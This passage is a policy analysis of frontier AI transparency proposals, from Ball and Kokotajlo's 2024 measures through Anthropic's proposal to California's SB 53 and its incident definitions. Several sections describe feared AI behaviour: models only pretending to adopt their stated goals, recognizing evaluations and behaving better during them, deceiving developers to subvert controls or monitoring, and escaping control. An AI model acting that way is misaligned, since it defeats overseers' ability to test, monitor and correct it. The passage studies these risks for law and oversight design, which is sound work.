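Under the proposal, a developer would inform the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. Anthropic, for example, would announce that a model had reached the next of the company's published safety levels. It would not have to explain how the model got there, which addressed Ball's concern about intellectual property. If the announcement went through the federal AI Safety Institute, the company could stay anonymous. Because the duty would begin when the developer observed the capability rather than when it released the model, it would cover models used only internally, as safety advocates wanted. But a company that set its thresholds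 high, or described them vaguely, would have little to report.

Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic had already done so in its "constitution" for Claude, and OpenAI in its "model spec" for ChatGPT. Ball and Kokotajlo argued that users could then tell faults from intended behavior, that outsiders would find mistakes in these documents as they do in published software, and that people have a democratic right to know what principles guide such powerful systems. Model weights and training details would stay private.

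Kokotajlo explained the democratic argument further in the interview. In OpenAI's document, the company's instructions rank above those of a business building on its model, which rank above the user's. No law required a company to reveal its own instructions, so an assistant that everyone used could be following an agenda known only to a few executives. This should trouble anyone who distrusts concentrated power, whatever they think of AI catastrophe. But publishing a model's goals doesn't show that the model has adopted them, and Kokotajlo feared that existing training methods might produce one that only pretended to.

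The measure on safety cases would require the most from companies. A safety case is a developer's explanation of why its model will behave as intended, or at least not cause a catastrophe. Companies would publish a version, with redactions if they chose, which addressed Kokotajlo's fear of decisions made behind closed doors. No regulator would have to approve it, so the measure didn't rely on the kind of inexpert agency Ball feared. Kokotajlo said a single paragraph would be enough for GPT-4, explaining that the model was too dumb to take over the world. More capable models would need many pages of experiments. Critics accused him of "safety washing", because other industries expect a safety case to be rigorous from the start. He replied that public questions would raise the standard as models improved.

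At OpenAI, he said, secrecy kept academics from hearing the arguments researchers had in the cafeteria about whether a model might merely pretend to be honest. The closest thing the company had to a technical plan for keeping AGI under control was an appendix of two or three pages in a research paper, and almost everyone he asked thought the plan would probably fail. He was still glad it was public, because outsiders could criticize it. Under the proposal, though, critics who found a flaw in a safety case could only point it out, and the company could still release the model.

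Finally, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed to start from SB 1047's protections for employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law. Employees would take their evidence to the government privately because, Ball said, they often couldn't substantiate a warning without revealing company secrets. He saw this as the way to enforce the other measures without government audits, since somebody inside a company would know if it broke its published safety plan. Labenz objected that a company might push out likely whistleblowers or tell fewer employees what it was doing. Ball admitted that he was making a bet. He guessed that about 250 people really mattered at these companies, and that many of them had integrity and would be hard to replace.

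### Law or promise

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that each measure could be either a law or a voluntary commitment. This was a considerable concession by Kokotajlo, who had told the governor two months earlier that voluntary disclosure was not enough. The wording also obscured a disagreement about what should follow disclosure. Kokotajlo told The Cognitive Revolution that he wanted regulation to move decisions about frontier AI from companies to the government and the public, and that transparency would prepare for "more competent weighty regulations" later. Ball still favored self-governance for the next couple of years, and thought transparency would help it go well.

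Legal requirements also matter more for some of the measures than for others. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their training goals voluntarily. But if safety cases are voluntary, a company can withhold bad results. Whistleblower protection is even harder to leave to companies, as OpenAI's exit agreement had shown, and until a law is passed, employees cannot report violations of it.

Zvi Mowshowitz praised the article in his newsletter, *AI #86*, but called its demands the least that companies could do and wanted ways to verify the disclosures and to intervene if they were alarming. The proposal's vagueness did not win over every opponent of regulation. The investor Marc Andreessen replied to Mowshowitz that most of the AI safety movement wanted to centralize AI in a few "opaque, black box" companies, even though the proposal was meant to make those companies less opaque. Mowshowitz concluded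 that there was no point in negotiating with him.

### Disagreements that the article left out

In the interview, Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether the companies deserved trust. Kokotajlo expected people across the industry, not only at OpenAI, to persuade themselves of whatever let them keep racing, and therefore to take far too much risk. Ball, who later announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he would work for the company, thought the leading developers were fairly responsible. He compared predictions of an OpenAI safety disaster to the many predictions of Apple's collapse in the 2000s. He added that his hunch should not settle public policy, which gives even someone who trusts the companies a good reason to want disclosure.

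They also disagreed about how dangerous mistakes in AI development would be. Ball's intuition was that developers could muddle through, fixing problems as they appeared, though he admitted that he did not know and that companies had an incentive to share his view. Kokotajlo compared AI developers to SpaceX engineers, who can let an empty Starship explode and learn from the wreckage but have to be much more careful before launching a crew. He thought AI developers could keep learning from failures until they neared AGI, when a single mistake might be irreversible. Disclosure is much more useful if Ball is right, because the public can respond to early failures. If Kokotajlo is right, the warning has to come before the failure. A safety case might provide that warning, but it would help only if critics could persuade the company to wait.

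Ball expected companies to work on making their models do what people want because this also makes a better product. Kokotajlo agreed that companies had given up little to do this so far, but he expected harder choices. For instance, a company might discover how to read a model's reasoning reliably, then find that the readable model needed three times as much computing power as an equally capable unreadable one. A safety case could make the company's choice public, but the unreadable model would still be cheaper.

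When Labenz suggested mandatory testing by outsiders, Kokotajlo strongly supported the idea. Ball preferred private institutions, which he compared to the insurance that merchants developed for cargo ships. He feared that government testers would make sure an AI never said anything offensive but overlook the risk of it killing people. Kokotajlo agreed that governments had botched many things and said he supported a government role only because he saw no better option.

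### Whether transparency has a lower downside

In TIME, Ball and Kokotajlo described transparency as "lower-downside" than other possible regulations. This is true in one respect, since a mistaken disclosure rule does not keep a good model off the market, as a mistaken licensing rule can. But disclosure can cause other harms.

The proposal is meant to protect trade secrets by making companies say what a model can do but not how they achieved it. This protection is imperfect, because rivals who learn that something is possible will know where to spend their money. Leaving out the methods also makes the disclosures less useful. Kokotajlo said that he could forecast AI progress much better if he knew exactly how Anthropic had trained its computer-using agent and how OpenAI had trained o1, but the four measures would not have required the companies to disclose this. Companies would also make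 their own redactions, and outsiders could not tell whether a blacked-out passage contained a valuable secret or an embarrassing result.

Announcing a capability may also show spies what is worth stealing. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events in its simulated AI races. Games cannot show how often this would really happen, but they make the risk hard to dismiss. The same paper suggests that compulsory transparency could play a critical role even if only government officials received the information, and Mowshowitz likewise thought the government most needed to see whatever was too dangerous to publish. However, if only officials receive the reports, knowledge of the most powerful systems stays with the companies and the top of the government, a situation Ball and Kokotajlo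 called inconsistent with a republic. The best compromise is probably a brief public notice, with the details going to officials.

The most serious objection is that disclosure could speed up a race between AI companies. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), companies that see a rival announce a breakthrough often rush their own releases and cut short planned safety evaluations. A rule requiring developers to announce capabilities before release could start that rush earlier.

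*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives this some support. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their risk of a setback. The effects the experiment was designed to test did not appear. But in a further analysis of 338 participants, seeing a rival choose unsafe development nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose it in the next round, other things being equal. Falling behind also seemed to make people less careful, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the analysis's two fullest versions. All the players could respond to their rivals' moves, so the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have made them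 safer. Players were also more likely to switch to safe development after a rival had chosen it, so credible safety cases might encourage caution.

Partial transparency may be worse than either secrecy or full openness. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) summarized *Racing to Ruin*, a theoretical paper that models two firms whose advancing technology could cause a disaster that ruins both. If each firm can monitor the other precisely enough, both eventually stop. But faster news also gives each firm a reason to wait until the other has stopped. When the firms trust each other moderately, a small increase in transparency can therefore make an early halt harder to achieve, before a larger increase makes it possible again. Ball and Kokotajlo's measures fell well short of precise monitoring, since they would reveal that a rival had reached a threshold but not whether it had stopped training.

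*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing also makes companies more secretive. A developer that discloses alone helps competitors who tell it nothing in return, and it will be tempted to stop when competition is fiercest. This is a strong reason to require disclosure from every developer by law rather than rely on voluntary promises. An American law could not bind developers that operate only in China. Kokotajlo's later policy roadmap *AI 2040*, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, imagines the United States and China agreeing to be open with each other about their AI research.

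## 2025: the case for gathering evidence first

Ball and Kokotajlo's article left open which companies would have to disclose, how often, and what would happen to one that lied. Three documents published within three weeks in the summer of 2025 began to answer these questions. A group of academics wrote the first for Governor Newsom; Ball and a legal scholar wrote the second; and Anthropic wrote the third. All three argued that nobody yet knew enough to tell companies how to build a frontier model safely, so the first laws should help produce that knowledge.

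### Trust but verify

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to advise the state. Their group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) endorsed no bill. It began with what an international scientific panel had called the "evidence dilemma", in which a government risks acting uselessly if it acts early and too late if it waits.

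Ball had wanted policy to react to known facts, and Newsom had wanted rules with an empirical basis. Bommasani and colleagues accepted this standard but argued that evidence includes tests, simulations and history as well as observed harm, since nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. A law can also make people produce evidence that is missing.

Their example of waiting too long was the internet. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, though computer scientists were already warning about security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained because the original design had become too hard to change.

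The examples of concealment came from the tobacco and oil industries. Cigarette makers confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When Congress acted in the 1960s, the companies lobbied successfully for a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The full evidence came out through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the companies at least $200 billion over the next 25 years. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. Exxon's scientists later forecast global warming quite accurately, but in public the company called such forecasts speculative.

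Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already published far more about their risks than cigarette makers ever had. Bommasani and colleagues agreed that the motives might differ. Their choice of cases is a larger weakness. They balanced their three warnings with short accounts of pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, all of which they counted as successes. They did not examine any disclosure law that cost a great deal and uncovered nothing, so their history cannot show how often that happens.

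The tobacco case is still useful because it shows why disclosure may fail even when good evidence exists. By the 1950s, published studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, but the companies cast doubt on the link for years afterwards. This is the reason for the group's principle of "trust but verify". Developers understand their own models better than anyone else, so the state should draw on their knowledge, but outsiders should be able to check what they say.

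Bommasani and colleagues identified five subjects on which companies told the public little: where they get their training data, how they reduce risks, how they guard model weights, how they test before release, and how people then use the models. They relied on a 2024 index that scored 14 developers for openness. The average score was 31 percent on measures to reduce risk and 15 percent on the effects of models in use. Companies already had much of the missing information on file, so publishing it would cost them little. The group also argued that AI companies were so far from good practice that they could become more open with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. That is plausible for facts that competitors already know, but less so for the results of testing a model's knowledge of weapons.

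Transparency mandates also faced a constitutional difficulty. American courts are more willing to uphold compelled disclosure when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". The name of a test and its result probably qualify, but a company's opinion of the odds of catastrophe may not.

The group looked to evaluators with no commercial tie to the developer for verification. Many researchers were willing to do this, but companies' terms of service often forbade it, and a researcher who exposed a flaw could lose access to the model or face a lawsuit. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for a legal safe harbor in March 2024. Bommasani and colleagues supported the idea, along with whistleblower protection that might also cover reports of dangers that aren't illegal.

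Their plan for reporting incidents resembled aviation's, except that developers would have to report, while users could do so voluntarily. The state would start with a short, tightly defined list of harms, to avoid a flood of trivial reports, and expand it as officials learned more. Agencies could keep details confidential and share anonymous lessons with other companies. The group admitted that people often fail to report even when required to, as with reactions to vaccines.

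### Rules for companies instead of models

None of this settled whom a law should cover. The usual choice was between regulating AI models and regulating their uses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) rejected both as a starting point. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, disagreed with Ball about how far regulation should displace ordinary tort law, so this was the second time in a year that Ball had written with someone who disagreed with him.

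Their example of regulating uses was HB 1709, a Texas bill that lawmakers considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, loans, insurance and similar matters. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a vacancy on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. Such a law burdens thousands of businesses and doesn't address the worst dangers. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, its users, who may be the people it deceives, can hardly be expected to notice.

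Regulating models raises a different problem because a law has to define which models it covers. SB 1047 and most later proposals used the amount of computing that went into training. That made sense while bigger training runs were the main way to make a better model, but a training threshold doesn't measure the extra thinking time that improved OpenAI's o1. Training computing is also awkward to measure, because developers restart failed runs and use one model to write training material for another. Lawmakers have to decide whether all that computing counts, and two states may decide differently.

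A legislature could instead regulate any model that proves dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this would be worse, because it would give developers a reason not to look for danger. A duty to publish bad results may give them the same reason.

The proposal would regulate companies rather than individual models. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The precedent is banking. American law regulates banks largely as institutions, because their products change constantly and a failure inside the bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. A drug, by contrast, doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. AI developers look more like banks, because a thief might steal a developer's training secret or an employee might sabotage its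 safety systems, and neither danger is a property of any model.

Applying the rule to companies rather than individual models also avoids disputes over what counts as a new model, since developers modify their models all the time. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and on how it had looked for them. It would also have to report between those intervals if it took a step likely to add serious risk. They called meaningful transparency requirements "prudent and warranted", and considered but did not recommend duties as heavy as those on nuclear power stations.

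OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, shows how a company trigger and a computing threshold can lead to different disclosure requirements. OpenAI didn't publish how much computing it used to train the model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it unlikely to have reached 10^26 operations. Even so, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding. A law covering only models above 10^26 would probably have required OpenAI to disclose nothing about it. Under the $1 billion company trigger, OpenAI would have had to report on the dangerous abilities of both o3-mini and its flagship model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts the company's spending on research computing alone at about $5 billion in 2024. The problem also extends to larger models. OpenAI used less computing for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, in a year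 when Epoch AI projected that the company's spending on research computing would rise to about $9 billion.

A model can also pass the computing threshold when its developer falls below the company trigger. Suppose a startup spends $400 million in a year, including $150 million on a single training run that passes 10^26 operations. The computing threshold covers its model, but a $1 billion company trigger doesn't cover the startup. This gap is deliberate. It spares small firms the cost of compliance and lets officials, who have little time and less expertise, concentrate on five or ten large companies. The company trigger also doesn't extend to smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $12.5 million in six years, and a fixed computing threshold would gradually cover firms that nobody had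 meant to regulate.

One objection to a threshold based on AI research spending is that a small firm might build something dangerous. Three weeks earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had warned against generic thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer with a very influential model. They also feared that such thresholds would catch large firms in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. Counting only AI research spending addresses the second worry but not the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that they had no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier. They were more confident about dealing with companies that split up to stay under the limit, because courts already know how to treat related firms as one and there would be few firms to watch.

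Legislators can combine the two triggers, and Ball and Ramakrishnan thought this a sensible intermediate step. California did so in SB 53 that September.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) came out on July 7, the same day as the Carnegie paper. It called for a state or federal law requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework covering weapons of mass destruction and models that act against their developers' intentions, and to certify that they were following it. With each new model, they would publish a system card summarizing the tests, the results and the precautions. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing laws that protect employees who report lawbreaking would provide some protection without a separate whistleblower statute.

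Anthropic wanted a combination of thresholds and offered figures it had discussed internally: about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Learnopoly's *Anthropic offers a targeted transparency framework for border AI systems* reports that an attorney general could seek fines and that companies would have 30 days to correct a failure.

| | Bommasani and colleagues | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Anthropic |
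|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Fit the threshold to the law's purpose; use computing only as a first filter | For example, $1 billion a year on AI research | About $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending, combined with measures of the model |
| Disclosure | Data, safety, security, testing and use | Regular reports on dangerous abilities and precautions, at a minimum | Safety framework and system cards |
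| Outside checks | Yes, with legal protection for evaluators | Possible, not recommended outright | Not among its core demands |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for developers | Not discussed in detail | Not among its core demands |
| Penalties | None specified | None specified | Fines, after 30 days to correct a failure |

Anthropic's proposal was the closest to a statute and the one that omitted independent verification. It would have required very little change at Anthropic. The company acknowledged that it already had a safety framework, as did OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its best argument for a law was that companies could no longer withdraw these commitments as their models grew more powerful. That is a real benefit, since companies will be most tempted to withdraw them when a dangerous model is also profitable. But a company that may rewrite its own framework can weaken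 its commitments and still comply, and a duty to be truthful about compliance won't prevent this.

### Voluntary bills in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed a more modest measure earlier. On September 20, 2024, nine days before the SB 1047 veto, Democrats Deborah Ross and Don Beyer and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024). The bill would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, add AI weaknesses to its national database of software flaws. NIST would also have gathered companies, academics and campaigners to define AI incidents and consider a voluntary system for reporting them. It would have had three years to report back and would have gained no new enforcement powers.

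The House science committee approved the bill by voice vote five days later, and SIIA, a software trade association, praised it. The bill was modest, but CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) reports that Bill Posey, a Florida Republican who backed its aim, wanted Congress rather than officials to define a "substantial" incident. Funding wasn't guaranteed either, and NIST had fallen so far behind that in February 2024 it temporarily stopped adding explanatory detail to the software flaws people reported to it. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, had introduced a companion bill in May. But AIP's *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* lists no action in the House after the committee vote, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

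Obernolte tried again with Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat, in December 2025. Office of Rep. Sarah McBride's *McBride Introduces Bipartisan “READ AI Models Act” to Bring More Transparency* (2025) compares their bill to a nutrition label. NIST would write templates, again voluntary, for developers to describe how a model works, what data went into it and how they tested it, so that a school district or small business could compare products. In June 2026, Ross and Beyer, with the Colorado Republican Jeff Hurd, brought back the incident bill as U.S. Congress' *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026). That month the House Science Committee sent both bills to the full House without a vote against either.

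Other federal proposals had more force. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025 would have protected employees, and Cybersecurity Dive reported on a later bipartisan House draft that would require large frontier developers to publish risk reports and hire licensed auditors. Bills that relied on voluntary participation most easily won support from both parties, but they would probably have gathered the least useful evidence, since a company with something to hide could decline to take part.

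### Agreement between rival forecasters

Kokotajlo found new allies for mandatory transparency in November 2025. He had led *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Also in April, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had published *AI as Normal Technology*, in which they predicted that AI would spread gradually, as electricity did. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought the two camps together. Participants at a two-day workshop that July had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and had been surprised to find none.

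In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the two groups wrote that frontier developers "should be required to be transparent" about their safety measures. They also wanted independent auditors to examine models both during and at the end of training, and governments to hire people who could understand the results. This was more than Ball and Kokotajlo had asked for, since Ball had preferred to leave checking to employees and private institutions.

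The essay's main addition was about what happens inside companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were openly trying to automate their own research. Kokotajlo's side expected this to produce an explosion in AI's abilities, while the Princeton side expected shortages of real-world data and experience to slow progress. Both thought rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and they wanted the public to learn about capabilities, safety methods and incidents quickly, without waiting for a system card on release day.

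Companies most like to publish scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. Both groups expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, so high scores would not show which group was right. They disagreed about whether a model that passes a programming test can replace a programmer. A company could help settle that by disclosing how much AI speeds up its own research. Asterisk reports that the authors were working on measures that would distinguish between the two predicted futures.

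### Who would read it, and what would change their minds

The case for gathering evidence first holds only if someone reads the disclosures and what they learn could change the law. Bommasani and colleagues expected journalists, academics and campaigners to notice problems before the government did, so they favored publication over private filing. Officials would use the same material to decide what to buy, which companies to investigate and whether to ask for new powers. But only officials would see confidential incident reports, and NIST's backlog shows that reports can arrive faster than an agency can study them. Several commenters on the California draft doubted that the state had enough technical staff to regulate AI at all.

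Company disclosures had already changed what some readers believed. Between the March 2025 draft and the final version in June, Bommasani and colleagues added new evidence of danger, much of it from the companies' own publications. OpenAI had said that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The group concluded that the evidence for such risks had grown, but did not say how much more evidence would justify holding a model back.

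Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would settle very little. Suppose frontier AI is either safe or carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A skeptic thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, and a safety advocate thinks there is a 70 percent chance. After five years without a catastrophe, the skeptic should have lowered their estimate only to 9 percent and the advocate to 68 percent, so their disagreement could last for decades.

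Reports of smaller incidents would help much more. Suppose that in any year the chance of a model seriously evading its developer's controls is 50 percent if AI is dangerous and 10 percent if it is safe. One such report in the first year should raise the skeptic's estimate that AI is dangerous from 10 percent to 36 percent. Five years without a report should lower the advocate's estimate from 70 percent to 11 percent, which would be a strong reason to relax the rules. These figures depend on honest reporting. If developers reported only one incident in ten, and the advocate knew it, five years without a report would lower the advocate's estimate only to about 65 percent. An incident law without some way of catching concealment would therefore mostly help people who already trusted the companies.

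Other findings could justify stricter law, such as an outside evaluator repeating a company's tests and getting much worse results, or a company releasing a model that had crossed the company's own danger threshold without the safeguards it had promised. Findings could also support lighter regulation. Bommasani and colleagues advised governments to ask about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. If careful trials kept finding that novices with the best models got no further toward a weapon than novices with a search engine, the case for licensing would weaken, and the state could drop some of the reporting requirements. Such a result would be unreliable if the models recognized the tests and behaved better during them, and there was already evidence in 2025 that models could often recognize tests.

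None of the three proposals specified in advance which findings would justify tightening or loosening the law. Bommasani and colleagues came closest, recommending "a concrete plan of action" for using what companies disclosed. Without such criteria, each side can read any result as support for what it already wanted. A call for more evidence can also become a way to put off a decision, as it did when cigarette makers paid for research bodies that always recommended further study.

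Anthropic, at least, changed its position within a year. In December 2025 it was still urging Congress to adopt its July proposal. By June 2026 it held that transparency alone was "not sufficient" and asked for independent evaluators, penalties that rise with a company's revenue, and some way to block or deter the release of very dangerous models (Anthropic, 2026). It wrote, "Self-assessment is not enough," a point the California group had argued a year earlier using the history of cigarettes.

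## September 2025: what California's SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) presented the law as a response to the recommendations of Bommasani and colleagues. It took effect on January 1, 2026 (CalMatters, 2025).

SB 53 requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, and it lets the state fine the largest of them for misleading the public or breaking their own rules. It doesn't set a standard that models must meet or give any official the power to stop a release.

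### Which companies it covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good results. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the total of 1.2 × 10^26 does. The count excludes the computing a model uses to reason before it answers, the gap that OpenAI's o1 had exposed.

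A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts such a training run, so some of its duties begin before the model exists. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. When the law passed, outside analysts thought only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had crossed the computing threshold, according to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

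| Duty | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it, review it every year |
| Transparency report at release | Basic facts about the model | Also summarize risk tests, their results and the role of outsiders |
| Risks from internal use | None | Send the state regular confidential summaries |
| Critical safety incidents | Report | Report |
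| False or misleading statements | None about catastrophic risk | Also none about following its framework |
| Employees who report dangers | No retaliation | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Fines for breaking the disclosure rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The $500 million threshold is based on revenue, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested research spending. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on research and sold nothing would have to disclose only the basic facts to the public. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that the bill would miss small companies with dangerous models, and they cited DeepSeek, as Bommasani and colleagues had. Their complaint was reasonable. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the computing threshold, although federal testers had found them far easier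 to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A promise the company writes itself

A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds, reviews this work before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and involves outside assessors. It must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, makes sure that staff follow the framework, and decides when to update it. The remaining two subjects are how the company draws on recognized standards and how it manages catastrophic risk from models that only its own staff use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight.

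The law doesn't specify how well a company must do any of this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that developers only had to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company that never uses outside assessors could presumably comply by saying so.

A large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. If a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test a model's safeguards before release, skipping the test is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. This is the most important provision in SB 53, because companies had previously been free to break such promises. It also doesn't require officials to know which precautions a model needs. The company's engineers choose the precautions, and the attorney general has to prove only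 that the company did not take them, which is much easier than proving that a model is unsafe.

The drawback is that the law makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. Suppose one developer promises three weeks of testing by two independent laboratories and another promises "appropriate testing". If each tests its model for one week with its own staff, only the first has clearly broken the law. A cautious lawyer would advise both to make the vague promise, although critics may embarrass a company whose framework is empty.

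A developer can also change its framework, but must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. It could therefore weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later. The text is somewhat unclear about which version would bind the developer in the meantime. SB 53 therefore doesn't lock in safety commitments, which Anthropic had hoped a law would do, though a company that weakens its commitments must disclose and justify the change.

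### What the public sees and what only the state sees

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to outsiders. Every report must give the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. They may put all this in a system card.

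The deadline fixes a defect in the White House commitments. Releasing a model weeks before its safety results, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now break the law if the model was above the computing threshold. Companies still have some discretion over updates. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

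SB 53 requires large developers to send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes the online portal for submitting these summaries and incident reports. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law, and no developer has to publish a transparency report about a model that stays inside the company.

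This gives the state some information, after a delay, about the systems that Ball and Kokotajlo feared companies would build in secret. A developer that files quarterly could use a powerful new model for almost three months before the state read anything about it, and the public would still know nothing. The trade groups called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them from OES. Theft is a real danger, though a summary should be much less useful to a thief than the model or the full test results.

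Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. No official approves the redactions beforehand. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies, which had worried Ball. SB 53 has no such provision, so an outsider who suspects that a company has hidden an embarrassing result has little recourse.

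SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. On its face, the ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as the required documents. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest misreading of test results is probably exempt, though an unreasonable one may not be. The ban is meant to secure the honesty that Grossman assumed, but it works only if someone can detect false or misleading statements.

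### What counts as a critical safety incident

The incident rules depend on the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

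Legislators excluded information that anyone could find in much the same form without a general-purpose AI model. This exclusion follows the advice of Bommasani and colleagues to look at marginal risk. Legislators also excluded lawful activity of the federal government and harm to which the model made no material contribution. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

A frontier developer has to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

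1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person is killed or physically hurt as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as defined above, comes to pass and does harm.
3. A "loss of control" over a frontier model kills or physically injures somebody.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

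Thieves could therefore copy the weights of the most capable model in the world, and its developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Nor would a developer have to report a model that escaped its control and did $900 million of damage to other companies' computers, as long as the model injured nobody and had not deceived the developer. The law does not define "loss of control", so even after an injury, it could be disputed whether the incident had to be reported.

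Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone is harmed, and the conditions are strict. Deceiving a customer or another company doesn't qualify. Neither does deception during a test designed to provoke it, although deception that turned up unexpectedly during a test of something else apparently would. The developer also initially judges whether the behavior materially increased catastrophic risk, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it did not.

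This is the kind of short list that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended, but it leaves out most AI equivalents of the near misses that pilots report. Singer and Phillips-Robins similarly wrote that the high bar would reduce the burden on companies but might make it harder for governments to prevent later harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the definition did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident in 2026, which Wiener called a mistake.

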